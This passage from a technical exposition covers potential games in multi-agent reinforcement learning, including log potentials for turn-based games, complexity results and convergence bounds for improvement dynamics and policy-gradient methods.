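|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 passes | 1.2 | 1 | −0.200 | −0.182 |
| Player 2 passes | 0.6 | 0.667 | 0.067 | 0.105 |
| Player 1 stays | 1.333 | 1.2 | −0.133 | −0.105 |
| Player 2 stays | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.100 | 0.182 |

The plain gains sum to −1/6, so by the loop test the game has no additive potential. The log gains sum to zero. Halving one player's rewards subtracts log 2 from Φ at every joint policy, so the differences in Φ between joint policies stay the same.

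Doubling player 2's values again would also fix this small case, so the game has a weighted potential among pure policies. But this fix does not extend to randomised policies. Suppose that, in the original game, player 2 switches between always staying and passing with probability 1/2, while player 1 switches between stay and pass as before. The gains are −0.2, 0.08, 0 and 0.133, which sum to 0.013 instead of zero. Other weights do not help, because the loop through the pure policies already requires equal weights for the two players.

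The same failure can occur among pure policies if there are more actions. Suppose player 2 has a third action that pays 0.8 and passes the token with probability 1/2. This action has the same effect as choosing between the first two with equal probability, so the loop that sums to 0.013 now involves only pure policies. The enlarged game has neither an exact nor a weighted potential, but Φ still tracks every log gain.

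A program can therefore test a game for a log potential by running the loop test on the logarithms of the values, which must all be positive. In practice, it multiplies the four ratios of new to old value around a loop and checks that the product is 1. The test with random policies from the previous section still works, because this product is also a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities.

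### The Cournot product

Monderer and Shapley's 1996 paper contains an older potential of the same kind, for Cournot competition. Each firm i chooses a quantity q_i of the same good. The price F(Q) depends on the total quantity Q, and every unit costs every firm the same amount c. Firm i's profit is q_i(F(Q) − c), and the potential is

q_1 q_2 ⋯ q_n (F(Q) − c).

The potential is firm i's profit multiplied by the other firms' quantities. Firm i doesn't control those quantities, so when it changes its own, the potential changes in the same proportion as its profit. The margin F(Q) − c corresponds to 1/D, and the quantities correspond to the rewards.

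Suppose two firms have no production costs and the price is 12 − Q. If each produces 3, both earn 3 × 6 = 18 and the potential is 3 × 3 × 6 = 54. If firm 1 produces 4 instead, its profit rises to 4 × 5 = 20 and the potential rises to 60, both increases of a ninth. In equilibrium, each firm produces 4 and earns 16, and the potential reaches its maximum of 64. As in the stay-or-pass game, the potential is highest where both players are worse off than they could be. The product of the profits is not a potential here either, because it falls from 324 to 300 when firm 1 raises its own profit by switching from 3 to 4.

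In the Cournot game, the shared factor, price minus cost, can be negative, but the firms' own factors, the quantities, are positive. The product therefore moves in the same direction as a firm's profit even when the price is below cost, although its logarithm is then undefined. In a Markov game, the shared factor 1/D is always positive, but the players' own factors, the rewards, can be negative. Multiplying a player's value by another player's negative reward reverses the direction of every change, so the rewards need a common sign.

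Nocke and Schutz (2025), in *Oligopoly, Complementarities, and Transformed Potentials*, define a transformed potential as an exact potential for the game obtained by applying the same increasing function to every player's payoff. They study firms that sell several products and compete on price. If the ratio of demand for any two products doesn't depend on the price of a third, each firm's profit is a common factor times a factor that depends only on its own prices. The product of the common factor and all the firms' own factors is then an ordinal potential, and its logarithm is a log potential.

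Nocke and Schutz also study which other transformations of profits could yield a potential. They require the potential to exist for any assignment of products to firms and any production costs. Under some smoothness conditions, every demand system that meets this requirement has a potential for either profits or their logarithms, so no other transformation is needed. One reason to fix the transformation is that Monderer and Shapley's test for exact potentials then applies to the transformed payoffs. No comparable test is known for ordinal potentials in games with continuous choices.

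### Players with rewards in two states

The proof breaks down if a player also earns in a state that someone else controls. The general form of the determinant formula is

V_i = (1/D) Σ_j C_ji r_i(j),

where r_i(j) is player i's expected reward in state j, and C_ji is the determinant of I − γP without row j and column i, multiplied by (−1)^{i+j}. Each C_ji depends on everyone's policy except player j's. With localised rewards, only the term with j = i remains, and it doesn't contain player i's row. Any other term does contain it.

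With two players this becomes

V_1 = [r_1(1)(1 − γp_22) + r_1(2) γp_12] / D,

where p_12 is the probability that player 1 passes and p_22 the probability that player 2 stays. Player 1's policy now appears in both terms of the numerator, next to quantities that player 2 controls. The logarithm of this sum doesn't split into a part for player 1 and a part for player 2, so the change in Φ no longer equals the change in log V_1.

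This can produce a cycle even if all rewards are non-negative. In the stay-or-pass game, let player 1 receive 1.4 for staying, 1 for passing, and 2 whenever player 2 holds the token. Player 2's rewards do not change.

1. When both stay, player 1 gains by passing, from 2.8 to 3.
2. Player 2 then gains by passing, from 1.2 to 1.333.
3. Player 1 then gains by staying, from 2.667 to 2.8.
4. Player 2 then gains by staying, from 1 to 1.2, which returns the game to "both stay".

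The loop covers all four pure joint policies, so the game has no pure equilibrium. Adding one rewarded state for one player removes both the potential and the pure equilibria it would guarantee.

Some games have localised rewards once a constant is subtracted from a player's reward in every state, which doesn't change any comparison between policies. For example, if a player receives 1 in all the other players' states and 1.6 or 2 in their own, subtracting 1 leaves 0.6 or 1 in their own state and 0 elsewhere. The log potential of the new game then rises whenever a player improves in the old one, although the logarithms of the old values may fail the loop test. This doesn't work for the game with the cycle. Subtracting 2 there leaves player 1 with −0.6 for staying and −1 for passing, while player 2's rewards are positive, so the signs disagree.

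A more general version of this check uses a number φ(s) for each state s. Subtracting φ(s) − γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) φ(s′) from a player's reward for every action a in every state s lowers the player's value from s by φ(s) under every joint policy. A program can solve a system of linear equations to look for numbers φ that make the player's rewards zero outside their own state. If it finds such numbers for every player, and the remaining rewards are all non-negative or all non-positive, the log potential applies.

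The proof also does not cover a player who controls two states, even if all of that player's rewards come in one of them. E_i still contains the row of the other state, so the player can change E_i.

A general repair of the argument is unlikely. Jin and colleagues prove that finding an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-hard even when each player controls one state, every action leads with certainty to a single next state, and all rewards are non-negative but can occur in many states. PPAD-hard means at least as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium of an arbitrary one-shot game, for which no polynomial-time method is known. If rewards are localised and the other conditions stay the same, improvement steps find an approximate equilibrium in polynomial time.

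Having few players doesn't make an equilibrium easy to find if each player controls many states. Constantinos Daskalakis, Noah Golowich and Kaiqing Zhang proved that finding one in a turn-based game is PPAD-hard even with two players. Hansen and Nie proved that computing an exact equilibrium of a two-player turn-based game is in PPAD, which makes the problem PPAD-complete. They also gave a simpler proof that finding an ε-approximate equilibrium is hard for every ε below about 0.0006, with rewards between 0 and 1 and values multiplied by 1 − γ.

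## How many improvement steps are needed

A potential guarantees that improvement steps end, but this may take a very long time. If each accepted step raises the potential by at least δ, and the potential starts R below its maximum, the procedure stops after at most R/δ steps. In the drivers' game from the first section, Φ is −9 at its lowest and −5 at its highest, and every improvement raises it by at least 2, so no improvement path has more than two steps.

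The difficulty is usually δ, which can be so small that the bound is useless if players accept every gain. If they accept only gains above a threshold, the threshold determines δ, but the procedure ends at only an approximate equilibrium.

### Additive potentials

An additive potential rises by exactly the mover's gain, so δ equals ε if players accept only gains of at least ε. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, values lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so one player's policy change moves Φ by at most 1/(1 − γ). Changing each player's policy in turn can transform any joint policy into any other, so R is at most n/(1 − γ) for n players. The bound is n/((1 − γ)ε) steps, or 1,000 steps for ten players with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1. If all players receive the same rewards, Φ is their common value, so R is at most 1/(1 − γ) and the bound is 100 steps for any number of players with the same γ and ε.

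These counts assume each step is a full best response. A program that switches one action at a time needs the smaller threshold worked out earlier, which is 0.0005 for 20 states and a uniformly random start. With that threshold, the bound for ten players rises to 200,000 steps. A full best response usually takes a few linear solves, so it is the better choice when players control many states.

*When Can We Learn General-Sum Markov Games* applies the counting argument to Nash coordinate ascent. In each round, every player computes a nearly best response to the others' current policies, and only the player with the largest estimated gain switches. The game has m players, H time steps and rewards between 0 and 1, so Φ has a range of at most mH.

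Gains are estimated from simulated play, with an error of up to ε/4. A player therefore switches only if the estimated gain exceeds ε/2, which guarantees a true gain of at least ε/4. The method stops within 4mH/ε rounds, where m is the number of players and H the number of time steps. When it stops, no estimated gain exceeds ε/2. The true gain may be ε/4 larger than the estimate, and the best response may gain up to ε/4 more than the nearly best one that was tested, so no player can gain more than ε. With ten players, ten time steps and ε = 0.1, the bound is 4,000 rounds. Exact values and exact best responses would reduce it to 1,000.

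### The log potential

Under localised rewards, Φ rises by the logarithm of the factor by which the mover's value increases. A value is at most 1/(1 − γ), so a gain of ε multiplies it by at least 1 + (1 − γ)ε, which gives a usable δ. The problem is that the range of Φ is unbounded, because Φ falls towards minus infinity as any player's reward approaches zero.

Jin and colleagues solve this with the reward floor of (1 − γ)ε/2 described earlier, which raises every value by between 0 and ε/2. Suppose the procedure stops because no switch gains ε/2 in the raised game. After any deviation, a player's original value is at most their raised value, which is at most ε/2 above their current raised value. The current raised value is at most ε/2 above the current original value, so no player can gain more than ε in the original game.

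Every accepted step gains at least ε/2, so it raises Φ by at least log(1 + (1 − γ)ε/2). For the range, Jin and colleagues use the fact that the eigenvalues of I − γP have sizes between 1 − γ and 1 + γ, so that D lies between (1 − γ)ⁿ and (1 + γ)ⁿ. The raised rewards lie between (1 − γ)ε/2 and 1. Together these give

n log((1 − γ)ε / (2(1 + γ))) ≤ Φ ≤ n log(1/(1 − γ)).

With n = 10, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the range is about 82.4 and each step adds at least 0.00499, so the procedure takes at most about 16,500 steps. If each player has two actions, there are only 1,024 pure joint policies, and no improvement path visits one twice, so counting policies gives a smaller limit. With 20 players, the bound is about 33,000 steps and there are 1,048,576 pure joint policies. At these settings, the bound is smaller than the number of policies from 15 players onwards.

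A good starting policy makes the bound much smaller. If each player starts with their highest-reward action, Φ starts no lower than the sum of the logarithms of these rewards, because D is at most 1. This limit on D holds because D is a product of the cycle factors 1 − γ^L described earlier, or an average of such products. Φ can never exceed that sum by more than n log(1/(1 − γ)), because no reward can be higher and D is at least (1 − γ)ⁿ.

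This start also makes the reward floor unnecessary. A player whose rewards are all zero never has a reason to move, so the product can leave that player out. Every other player starts with a positive reward and, as shown earlier, keeps one. Players can therefore accept gains of ε in the original game, and the number of steps is at most

n log(1/(1 − γ)) / log(1 + (1 − γ)ε).

The table compares the bounds for γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and players who each control one state with two actions.

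| | 10 players | 20 players |
|---|---|---|
| Additive potential | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Log potential with the reward floor | about 16,500 | about 33,000 |
| Log potential, starting from the highest rewards | about 2,300 | about 4,600 |
| Number of pure joint policies | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |

If all rewards are zero or negative, the same bound holds when each player starts with the smallest loss. In the stay-or-pass game, the highest-reward start is "both pass", which is already the better of the two equilibria. In general, though, the highest-reward start does not guarantee a better result.

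To turn steps into running time, let A be the total number of actions of all players. One pass of the procedure takes on the order of n³A operations, so the total is

O( n⁴A/((1 − γ)ε) · log(1/((1 − γ)²ε)) ).

For ten players with two actions each, a pass takes about 20,000 operations, so 16,500 passes take about 330 million, which a computer can do in seconds. The rank-one formula described earlier reduces the total by a factor of n².

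### Why exact equilibria are harder

These bounds grow in proportion to 1/ε. For ten players and γ = 0.9, reducing ε from 0.1 to one millionth raises the best bound from 2,300 to about 230 million steps. To prove that a procedure reaches an exact equilibrium, we would need an ε smaller than any gain that can occur in the game.

Such gains can be tiny even when the numbers in the game are simple. Suppose γ = 1/2 and each player receives 1 whenever the token arrives. A player who gets it back every 21 steps has value 1/(1 − 2⁻²¹), and one who gets it back every 20 steps has value 1/(1 − 2⁻²⁰), a difference of about 1 in 2.1 million. With 21 players, this ε gives a bound of about 61 million steps, almost thirty times the number of pure joint policies if each player has two actions. The smallest gain shrinks exponentially as the number of states grows, so the counting argument gives no polynomial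 bound for exact equilibria.

*Avoiding the Worst* (Ahunbay, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) cites constructions from 1991 and 2008 of potential games in which best responses need exponentially many steps. A different algorithm might still find an equilibrium quickly. The class PLS, short for polynomial local search, helps in studying whether one exists. It contains the problems in which every candidate solution has a score, and a fast procedure can either improve a given candidate or confirm that no local change improves it. Finding a pure equilibrium of a potential game is in PLS. The candidates are the joint choices, the potential is the score, and a local change is a deviation by one player.

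In 2004 Alex Fabrikant, Christos Papadimitriou and Kunal Talwar proved that finding a pure Nash equilibrium is PLS-complete for network congestion games, in which each player chooses a route through a road network. A polynomial-time method for these games would solve every problem in PLS in polynomial time, and no such method is known.

The hardness result concerns games with many players and a short description, such as a road map with a travel-time formula for each road. If the input lists the potential of every joint choice, a program can look up the largest entry. A one-shot game is a Markov game with one state, so the hardness carries over to Markov potential games whose rewards come from formulas. It doesn't affect turn-based games in which all players receive the same rewards, because a single decision-maker's optimal policy is an exact equilibrium in those games, and linear programming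 finds it.

Turn-based games with localised rewards lie in between. Finding an exact pure equilibrium in these games is in PLS, because a program can compute r_1 r_2 ⋯ r_n / D exactly and look for an improving switch in polynomial time. Jin and colleagues do not prove that the problem is PLS-complete, and they give a polynomial-time algorithm for exact equilibria only in a special case.

### Weaker and stronger requirements on the endpoint

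Ahunbay and colleagues prove that finding a suitable joint choice in a potential game is still PLS-complete even if the only requirement is that no player chooses the single worst action against the others' choices. This holds for every fixed number of actions. With two actions, the requirement is the same as playing a best response, but with ten it allows nine of them.

Stopping at an ε-Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain more than ε by switching actions, limits the number of improvement steps. In a one-shot potential game with n players and payoffs between 0 and 1, it takes at most n/ε steps, because each step raises the potential by at least ε. Stopping once every player's action ranks high enough gives no such limit, because a rule about ranks sets no minimum on how much each step raises the potential. Players at an ε-Nash equilibrium may still be choosing their worst actions if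 the payoff differences are small, and Ahunbay and colleagues note that neither condition implies the other.

The problem becomes easy only if some players are exempt from the requirement. Suppose a share p of the players must choose among the top share q of their actions. A randomised algorithm finds such a joint choice in polynomial time if p is at most q, but the problem is NP-hard in general games if p is larger. The first case is easy because a player who picks uniformly at random chooses one of these top actions with probability at least q. With ten actions, it is therefore easy to find a joint choice in which 90% of the players avoid their worst action, but for playing a best response the share is only 10%.

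Allowing randomised equilibria doesn't remove the difficulty either. Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan (2026), in *The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games*, prove that finding any exact equilibrium, pure or mixed, is CLS-complete in both classes of games. CLS is the class of problems in both PLS and PPAD. The result for congestion games holds even when the travel time on each road is proportional to the number of users.

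In a network coordination game, the two players in each linked pair receive the same payoff, which depends on both their choices. When each player has two actions, the potential is a polynomial in the players' probabilities with no squared variables. A joint policy is an equilibrium exactly when no player can raise the polynomial by shifting their own probability. John Fearnley and colleagues proved in 2025 that the corresponding problem for polynomials with squares is CLS-complete. The new proof replaces each square with the product of two copies of the variable. At any equilibrium, either the copies agree and directly give a solution to the problem with squares, or a set of yes-or-no variables is at a local optimum that also gives one.

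Equilibrium refinements, which exclude implausible equilibria, do not make pure equilibria much harder to find. A perfect equilibrium, for example, is one that survives rare mistakes by every player. Formally, it is a limit of equilibria of games in which players must play each action with at least some small probability, as that probability goes to zero. Anagnostides, Balcan and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* that finding a pure perfect equilibrium of a potential game is also PLS-complete, so it is as hard as finding an ordinary pure equilibrium.

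Their method runs best responses in the game with mistakes but keeps the probability of a mistake as a symbol instead of giving it a numerical value. Values are then polynomials in that symbol, and the method compares two of them by their constant terms, then by the next coefficients if those are equal, and so on. In some games, best responses reach an ordinary equilibrium in polynomially many steps but need exponentially many to reach a perfect one, and in others the reverse is true. A bound proved for one kind of equilibrium therefore does not carry over to the other.

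Outside potential games, even writing down an exact equilibrium can be difficult. Hansen and Nie prove that computing an exact stationary equilibrium of a four-player turn-based game is at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of square roots exceeds a given number, which can require very many digits when the two are close. A pure equilibrium avoids this difficulty because it can be written as a list of actions.

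### When exact equilibria take few steps

In some games, improvements cannot be arbitrarily small. *On Finding Pure Nash Equilibria of Discrete Preference Games* (Ishizuka and Kamiyama, 2022) studies players on a network who each have a favourite option but also want to match their neighbours. Suppose a player's penalty is 0.4 for choosing anything but the favourite, plus 0.6 for each neighbour who chooses differently. Since the number of mismatches is whole, every improvement lowers the player's penalty by at least 0.2. The total of all penalties, with each mismatched pair counted once, is a potential that falls by the same amount. For ten players who are all linked, this potential is at most 4 + 27 = 31, so best responses stop within 155 steps.

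The paper's formula gives 0.4 as the smallest gain because it leaves out players who abandon their favourite. A player whose only neighbour disagrees has a penalty of 0.6, which would fall to 0.4 after giving in, so the gain is only 0.2. For fixed penalties, the number of steps still grows at most with the square of the number of players, as the paper concludes.

In other games, changing the payoffs removes the tiny gains. Suppose n drivers each choose one of m roads, and a road's travel time depends only on how many drivers use it. There are then at most nm different travel times. Replacing each one with its rank in sorted order doesn't change which switches are improvements, because a driver who considers switching compares only two travel times. The new game is also a congestion game, and its potential is a sum of n ranks, each at most nm. Every improvement lowers the potential by at least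 1, so the drivers reach an exact equilibrium within n²m steps, however small the original differences in travel time.

Replacing travel times with ranks doesn't work when a route consists of several roads, because it can change which of two sums is larger. This obstacle separates the easy one-road games from the PLS-complete ones. In 2008 Heiner Ackermann, Heiko Röglin and Berthold Vöcking proved a polynomial bound on the number of best responses for matroid congestion games, a broader class that includes the one-road case. *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* extends the bound to perfect equilibria when all players have the same options.

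Jin and colleagues give exact polynomial algorithms for turn-based games with localised rewards in which every action leads to one certain next state and a player's reward doesn't depend on the action. If rewards are positive, each player then has only one aim, which is to get the token back as soon as possible. A player with reward r whose state lies on a cycle of length L has value r/(1 − γ^L), so a shorter cycle is always better. The algorithm treats states as points and actions as arrows:

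1. Find the shortest cycle in the graph and have the players on it follow it.
2. Delete all arrows that leave the states on that cycle.
3. Repeat until no cycles remain, then let the remaining players choose any action.

A player on a chosen cycle cannot gain by sending the token to a state on an earlier cycle, because it would never come back. Any other route back to the player uses arrows that were still in the graph when the algorithm chose the cycle, so it takes at least as long. The remaining players cannot get the token back. Suppose players 1, 2 and 3 pass the token in a ring, but player 3 can also send it to player 4, who must return it to player 3. With γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1, player 3's value is 3.69 in the ring and 5.26 in the exchange with player 4. The algorithm chooses the exchange, and players 1 and 2 never get the token back. The algorithm runs in O(nA² log n) time.

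If rewards are negative, each player wants the token to return as late as possible or never. Jin and colleagues use ordinary improvement steps, in which any player can switch to a longer cycle or to a path that doesn't return. Each switch either reduces the number of cycles by one or keeps it the same and increases the number of states on cycles. There are at most n² switches, and the total running time is O(n²A).

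The same count works for positive rewards, because reversing the sign of every reward reverses every improvement step. The count is n + 1 times the number of cycles, minus the number of states on cycles. With positive rewards, it is a whole number between 1 and n² that rises with every improvement, so improvement steps reach an exact equilibrium in at most n² − 1 steps from any start. For ten players that is at most 99 steps, even though the gains in value may be tiny. If rewards depend on the action, a player may accept a longer cycle in return for a higher reward, so the count can fall when a player improves.

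## Running improvement dynamics with estimated values

The step counts so far assume that a program can compute every value exactly. If the transitions and rewards are unknown, the program has to estimate values by playing the game and averaging what it observes, so every value has some error. A change that looks like an improvement may then make the player worse off, and each step requires samples as well as arithmetic.

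### How much error a step can tolerate

The simplest way to estimate values is to fix everyone's policies, run the game many times from the agreed start and average the discounted totals. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, each total lies between 0 and 10. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of bounded random quantities, 100 ln(2/p)/(2η²) runs are enough to bring the average within η of the true value with probability at least 1 − p. An error of 0.05 with p = 0.01 takes about 106,000 runs, and halving the error takes four times as many.

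In the stay-or-pass game, suppose the rewards are noisy and each value estimate can be off by 0.12. Both players start by staying, which is an equilibrium. Staying is worth 1.2 to player 1 and passing is worth 1, but the estimates are 1.08 and 1.12. Player 1 switches to passing for an apparent gain of 0.04 but actually loses 0.2, and Φ falls from 0.365 to 0.182. In the next round, player 1 gets a better estimate and switches back. The program can repeat this cycle as long as such estimation errors recur, even though the game has a potential.

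Let g be the largest possible error in an estimated gain, which is twice the largest error in a value. If a player switches only when the estimated gain exceeds a threshold τ, the true gain exceeds τ − g, so every switch raises the potential if g is at most τ. When no estimated gain exceeds τ, no player can truly gain more than τ + g. To guarantee an ε-Nash equilibrium, we therefore set τ = ε − g. Each switch then gains at least ε − 2g, so g must be less than ε/2 to keep this bound positive.

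A smaller error g requires more runs per estimate, in proportion to 1/g², but it also makes each accepted step larger, so fewer steps are needed. The table assumes exact best responses and an additive potential with range R.

| Error in a gain | Threshold | Smallest true gain | Most steps | Relative number of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε/10 | 0.9ε | 0.8ε | 1.25 R/ε | 125 |
| ε/4 | 0.75ε | 0.5ε | 2 R/ε | 32 |
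| ε/3 | 0.67ε | 0.33ε | 3 R/ε | 27 |
| 0.45ε | 0.55ε | 0.1ε | 10 R/ε | 49 |

The total is smallest at g = ε/3, and at g = ε/4 it is only about a fifth larger. For a log potential, the same condition ensures that every step is an improvement, but the number of steps follows from the logarithm of the gain, as in the previous section.

The error bound has to hold for every estimate the dynamics use. With ten players, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the dynamics may take 3,000 steps with 20 estimates each. Keeping the chance of any failure among these 60,000 estimates below 1% requires about 2.9 million runs per estimate, roughly three times as many as a single estimate would need at the same confidence.

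The switch with the largest estimated gain also tends to be one whose gain is overestimated. If 20 candidate switches all have a true gain of zero and their estimates have independent normal errors with standard deviation σ, the largest estimate averages about 1.9σ. A program should therefore test the chosen switch again with new runs before accepting it.

### The sample cost of Nash coordinate ascent

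As the previous section showed, Nash coordinate ascent, the method of Song, Mei and Bai, stops within 4mH/ε rounds for m players and H time steps. In each round every player learns a best response, to within ε/4, by playing against the others' frozen policies. For one player with S states and A_i actions, this takes on the order of H³SA_i/ε² episodes. Multiplying the two gives a total of order

mH⁴S(A_1 + ⋯ + A_m)/ε³,

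leaving out constants and logarithms. With ten players, ten time steps, 20 states, two actions each and ε = 0.1, that is 4,000 rounds of 40 million episodes, or 160 billion.

The accuracy ε affects the total most, because halving ε multiplies the total by eight. The number of actions matters much less. Ten players with ten actions each have ten billion joint actions, but the total grows only with their 100 individual actions, because no player has to try every combination.

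The method is also wasteful because only one player switches per round. With ten players, nine of the ten learned policies go unused. A program could instead switch the first player it finds with a sufficient gain. The bound on the number of steps would still hold, and the program would need to check every player only when nobody switches.

### Estimating the game once

If a simulator can start the game in any state, the program can estimate the rewards and transition probabilities once and then compute the improvement steps exactly on the estimated game. It doesn't need new samples for each step.

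Suppose each estimated reward is within e_r of the truth, and each estimated row of next-state probabilities puts at most a share d of its probability in the wrong place. Write V̂ and P̂ for the estimated game's values and transitions. For any joint policy,

V̂ − V = (I − γP̂)⁻¹ [r̂ − r + γ(P̂ − P)V].

Values range over at most 1/(1 − γ), so each estimated value is within e = (e_r + γd/(1 − γ))/(1 − γ) of the true value. An equilibrium of the estimated game is therefore a 2e-Nash equilibrium of the real one. With exact rewards, γ = 0.9 and d = 0.001, e is 0.09. If every action has two possible next states, reaching that accuracy takes about 4.1 million draws per action, or 83 million in total for ten players with two actions each.

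This approach suits the log potential particularly well. The determinant identity holds for any transition probabilities, so an estimated turn-based game with localised rewards has an exact log potential, and improvement steps in that game must end however poor the estimates are. The errors affect only how good the endpoint is in the real game. Small errors in the transitions can destroy an additive potential unless all players have the same rewards, but even then the estimated game is still a Markov α-potential game with α at most 2e.

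The approach is less useful when many players choose in the same state, because the program would have to sample every joint action.

### All players moving together

When players learn one at a time, most of them are idle, so much of the research lets everyone update in every round. Full best responses are unsafe when everyone updates at once, and they behave differently from small steps. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues find that the cycles of length two described earlier also appear in games without a potential if the players' payoffs are sufficiently correlated.

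In a Markov potential game, a player's value and Φ differ only by a term that the player can't influence, so V_i and Φ have the same gradient with respect to player i's own action probabilities. If every player takes a small step along their own gradient, the combined update is a gradient step on Φ. Leonardos and colleagues build their convergence proof on this fact.

The coordination game from earlier shows why the steps must be small. If p and q are the probabilities that players 1 and 2 play A, the common value is 10(pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)). A gradient step of size η changes p by η(10q − 5) and q by η(10p − 5). If the players start at p = 0.9 and q = 0.2, they mostly mismatch and the value is 2.6.

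With η = 0.02, the next policies are p = 0.84 and q = 0.28, and the value rises to 3.5. After 13 steps, both players always play A. With η = 0.4, the step overshoots to p = 0 and q = 1, the value drops to 0, and the players keep swapping actions forever.

To find the limit on the step size η, let S = p + q − 1 and D = p − q. The value is 5 + 5(S² − D²), and each step multiplies S by 1 + 10η and D by 1 − 10η until a probability reaches 0 or 1. The value can therefore fall only if η exceeds 0.2. If the players start exactly mismatched, with p + q = 1, S stays at zero, so small steps lead to the mixed equilibrium where both players choose uniformly at random and the value is 5.

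In general, the safe step size depends on how fast the gradient of Φ can change. *Convergence and Price of Anarchy Guarantees of the Softmax Policy Gradient* (Chen, Zhang and Doan, 2022) bounds this rate by 41N/(4(1 − γ)³) for N players using softmax policies, in which action probabilities are proportional to exponentials of adjustable parameters. With ten players and γ = 0.9, the bound is 102,500, so the usual step size of one over the bound is about 0.00001.

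Small simultaneous gradient steps on the log values increase the log potential, as shown earlier. When rewards are positive, steps on the values themselves also increase it, because the gradient of V_i is V_i times the gradient of log V_i, so the two gradients point in the same direction.

### Rates for policy gradients

A small gradient is useful only if it implies that no player can gain much by changing its own policy. As shown earlier, the gain from a best response is a sum of look-ahead gains, weighted by how often the new policy visits each state. The gradient contains the same look-ahead gains, weighted by the current policy's visits. The mismatch coefficient is the ratio of the new policy's visits to the current policy's. With a uniformly random start over |S| states, it is at most |S|/(1 − γ), which is 200 for 20 states and γ = 0.9.

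As long as some player can gain more than ε, the gradient is thus at least a fixed multiple of ε, and each step raises Φ by an amount proportional to ε². The number of updates is therefore of order 1/ε², as Leonardos and colleagues proved in 2021 for exact gradients. With gradients estimated from play, their bound is of order 1/ε⁶.

The gradient estimate uses runs that stop with probability 1 − γ at each step. It multiplies a player's total reward in a run by the sum of the gradients of the log probabilities of the actions the player took. The derivative of log π is 1/π, so taking an action with probability 0.01 contributes a term of 100 to the sum. To keep the variance finite, each player chooses an action uniformly at random with a small probability, which makes the policy slightly worse.

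Cheng, Zhou and colleagues extended the method from discounted totals to the average reward per step in *Provable Policy Gradient Methods for Average-Reward Markov Potential Games*. Their version needs on the order of 1/ε² updates with exact gradients and 1/ε⁵ samples with estimated ones.

The natural policy gradient rescales the gradient so that a state's update no longer depends on how often play visits that state. For softmax policies, each player multiplies each action's probability by exp(η × look-ahead gain) and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. If two equally likely actions have look-ahead gains of 1 and −1 and η is 0.1, their probabilities become 0.55 and 0.45.

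In 2022, one group proved that independent natural gradients converge in Markov potential games but gave no rate, and another proved that the average remaining gain after K updates is of order 1/√K. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) improved this to 1/K, the same order as for a single player, so the number of updates needed to reach accuracy ε grows as 1/ε. They assume that a player's best action is better than the second best by some minimum amount, called the suboptimality gap.

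*Natural Policy Gradient for Bayesian Network Policies in Markov Potential Games* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the 1/K rate to policies in which some players see others' current choices before acting. If each player sees the choices of all players before them, every near-equilibrium also comes close to maximising Φ, which is not true of independent policies. However, the bound contains the factor 1/ν^κ, where ν is the smallest probability of any action and κ is the largest number of choices that a player sees. For ν = 0.1 and κ = 9, this factor is a billion.

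Their theorem requires a positive gap at every joint policy. Look-ahead values change continuously with the policies, so a player's best action can change only by passing through a tie, where the gap is zero. For independent policies, the condition therefore holds only if each player has one action in each state that is best whatever the joint policy. The coordination game fails this condition because A and B are equally good for player 1 when player 2 plays each half the time. A run that avoids such ties may still converge quickly, but nobody can check in advance whether a run will avoid them.

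Even when the gap is positive, the number of updates required for the guarantee can be large. For two players with two actions each in a single state, γ = 0.9, rewards up to 1, a gap of 1 and ν = 0.1, the theorem requires about 170,000 updates to guarantee an average remaining gain of 0.1.

### One player at a time with gradients

When everyone updates at once, each player learns in an environment that keeps changing. Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Best-Response Dynamics for Cooperation in Markov Potential Games*, avoid this by letting only one player update at a time. That player then faces a one-player decision process, so convergence results from single-agent reinforcement learning apply to the player's value. In a Markov potential game, Φ rises by the same amount as that value, so the results carry over to the whole game. Chen, Zeng and colleagues also prove the first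 guarantees on how far the outcome of such updates can fall short of the best cooperative outcome, and report that updating in turn significantly improved cooperation for several policy gradient methods, in classic and more complex games.

The 2022 preprint by Chen, Zhang and Doan works out a version of this idea. In each round, every player tries K natural-gradient updates while the others stay fixed, and only the player with the largest gain keeps the new policy. If K is at least 4/((1 − γ)²ε), every trial comes within ε/2 of a best response. The method can therefore stop when no trial gains more than ε/2. This happens within 2R/ε rounds, where R is again the range of Φ.

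With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, K is 4,000. If all players receive the same rewards between 0 and 1, R is at most 10, so the method takes up to 200 rounds and 800,000 updates per player. In a known game, Howard's method is much better because it finds each best response by solving a few linear systems. However, gradient updates also work with estimated values and with neural networks.

In the preprint's experiments, however, simultaneous natural gradients converged fastest and achieved the highest total value, followed by one-at-a-time natural gradients and then plain gradients. The game had two, three or five players, each with a local state of 0 or 1 and an action that set the next local state correctly with probability 0.9. All players received the same reward, which was higher when more of them shared a local state. Of the values of K tested, from 1 to 50, the best was 5 for three and five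 players and 50 for two, both far below the theoretical 4,000.

These tests used exact gradients and identical rewards, which favour simultaneous steps because no player's estimates go out of date. The preprint's result and the later one are therefore compatible, but neither shows which schedule is better when players learn from samples. Updating one player at a time has the simpler proof and is safer when a coordinator can decide whose turn it is.

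### Approximate potentials and Nash regret

Many learning methods don't stop at an equilibrium, so their guarantees refer to the whole run. The Nash regret after T rounds is the average, over the rounds, of the largest gain available to any player:

(1/T) Σ_t max_i [ max_{π′_i} V_i(π′_i, π^t_−i) − V_i(π^t) ],

where π^t is the joint policy in round t. If the Nash regret is at most ε, at least one round's policy is an ε-Nash equilibrium, and at least half of the rounds have 2ε-Nash equilibria. The last round may be worse, so a program has to evaluate several of its policies to find a good one. Some papers leave out the division by T, in which case a regret of order T^{4/5} is an average of order T^{−1/5}.

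The bound is easy to derive when the player with the largest gain switches to an exact best response in each round. In a Markov α-potential game, a player's gain from changing policy differs from the change in Φ by at most α, so Φ rises each round by at least the largest gain minus α. Φ can't rise by more than its range R in total, so the Nash regret over T rounds is at most R/T + α, and the α term doesn't shrink as T grows.

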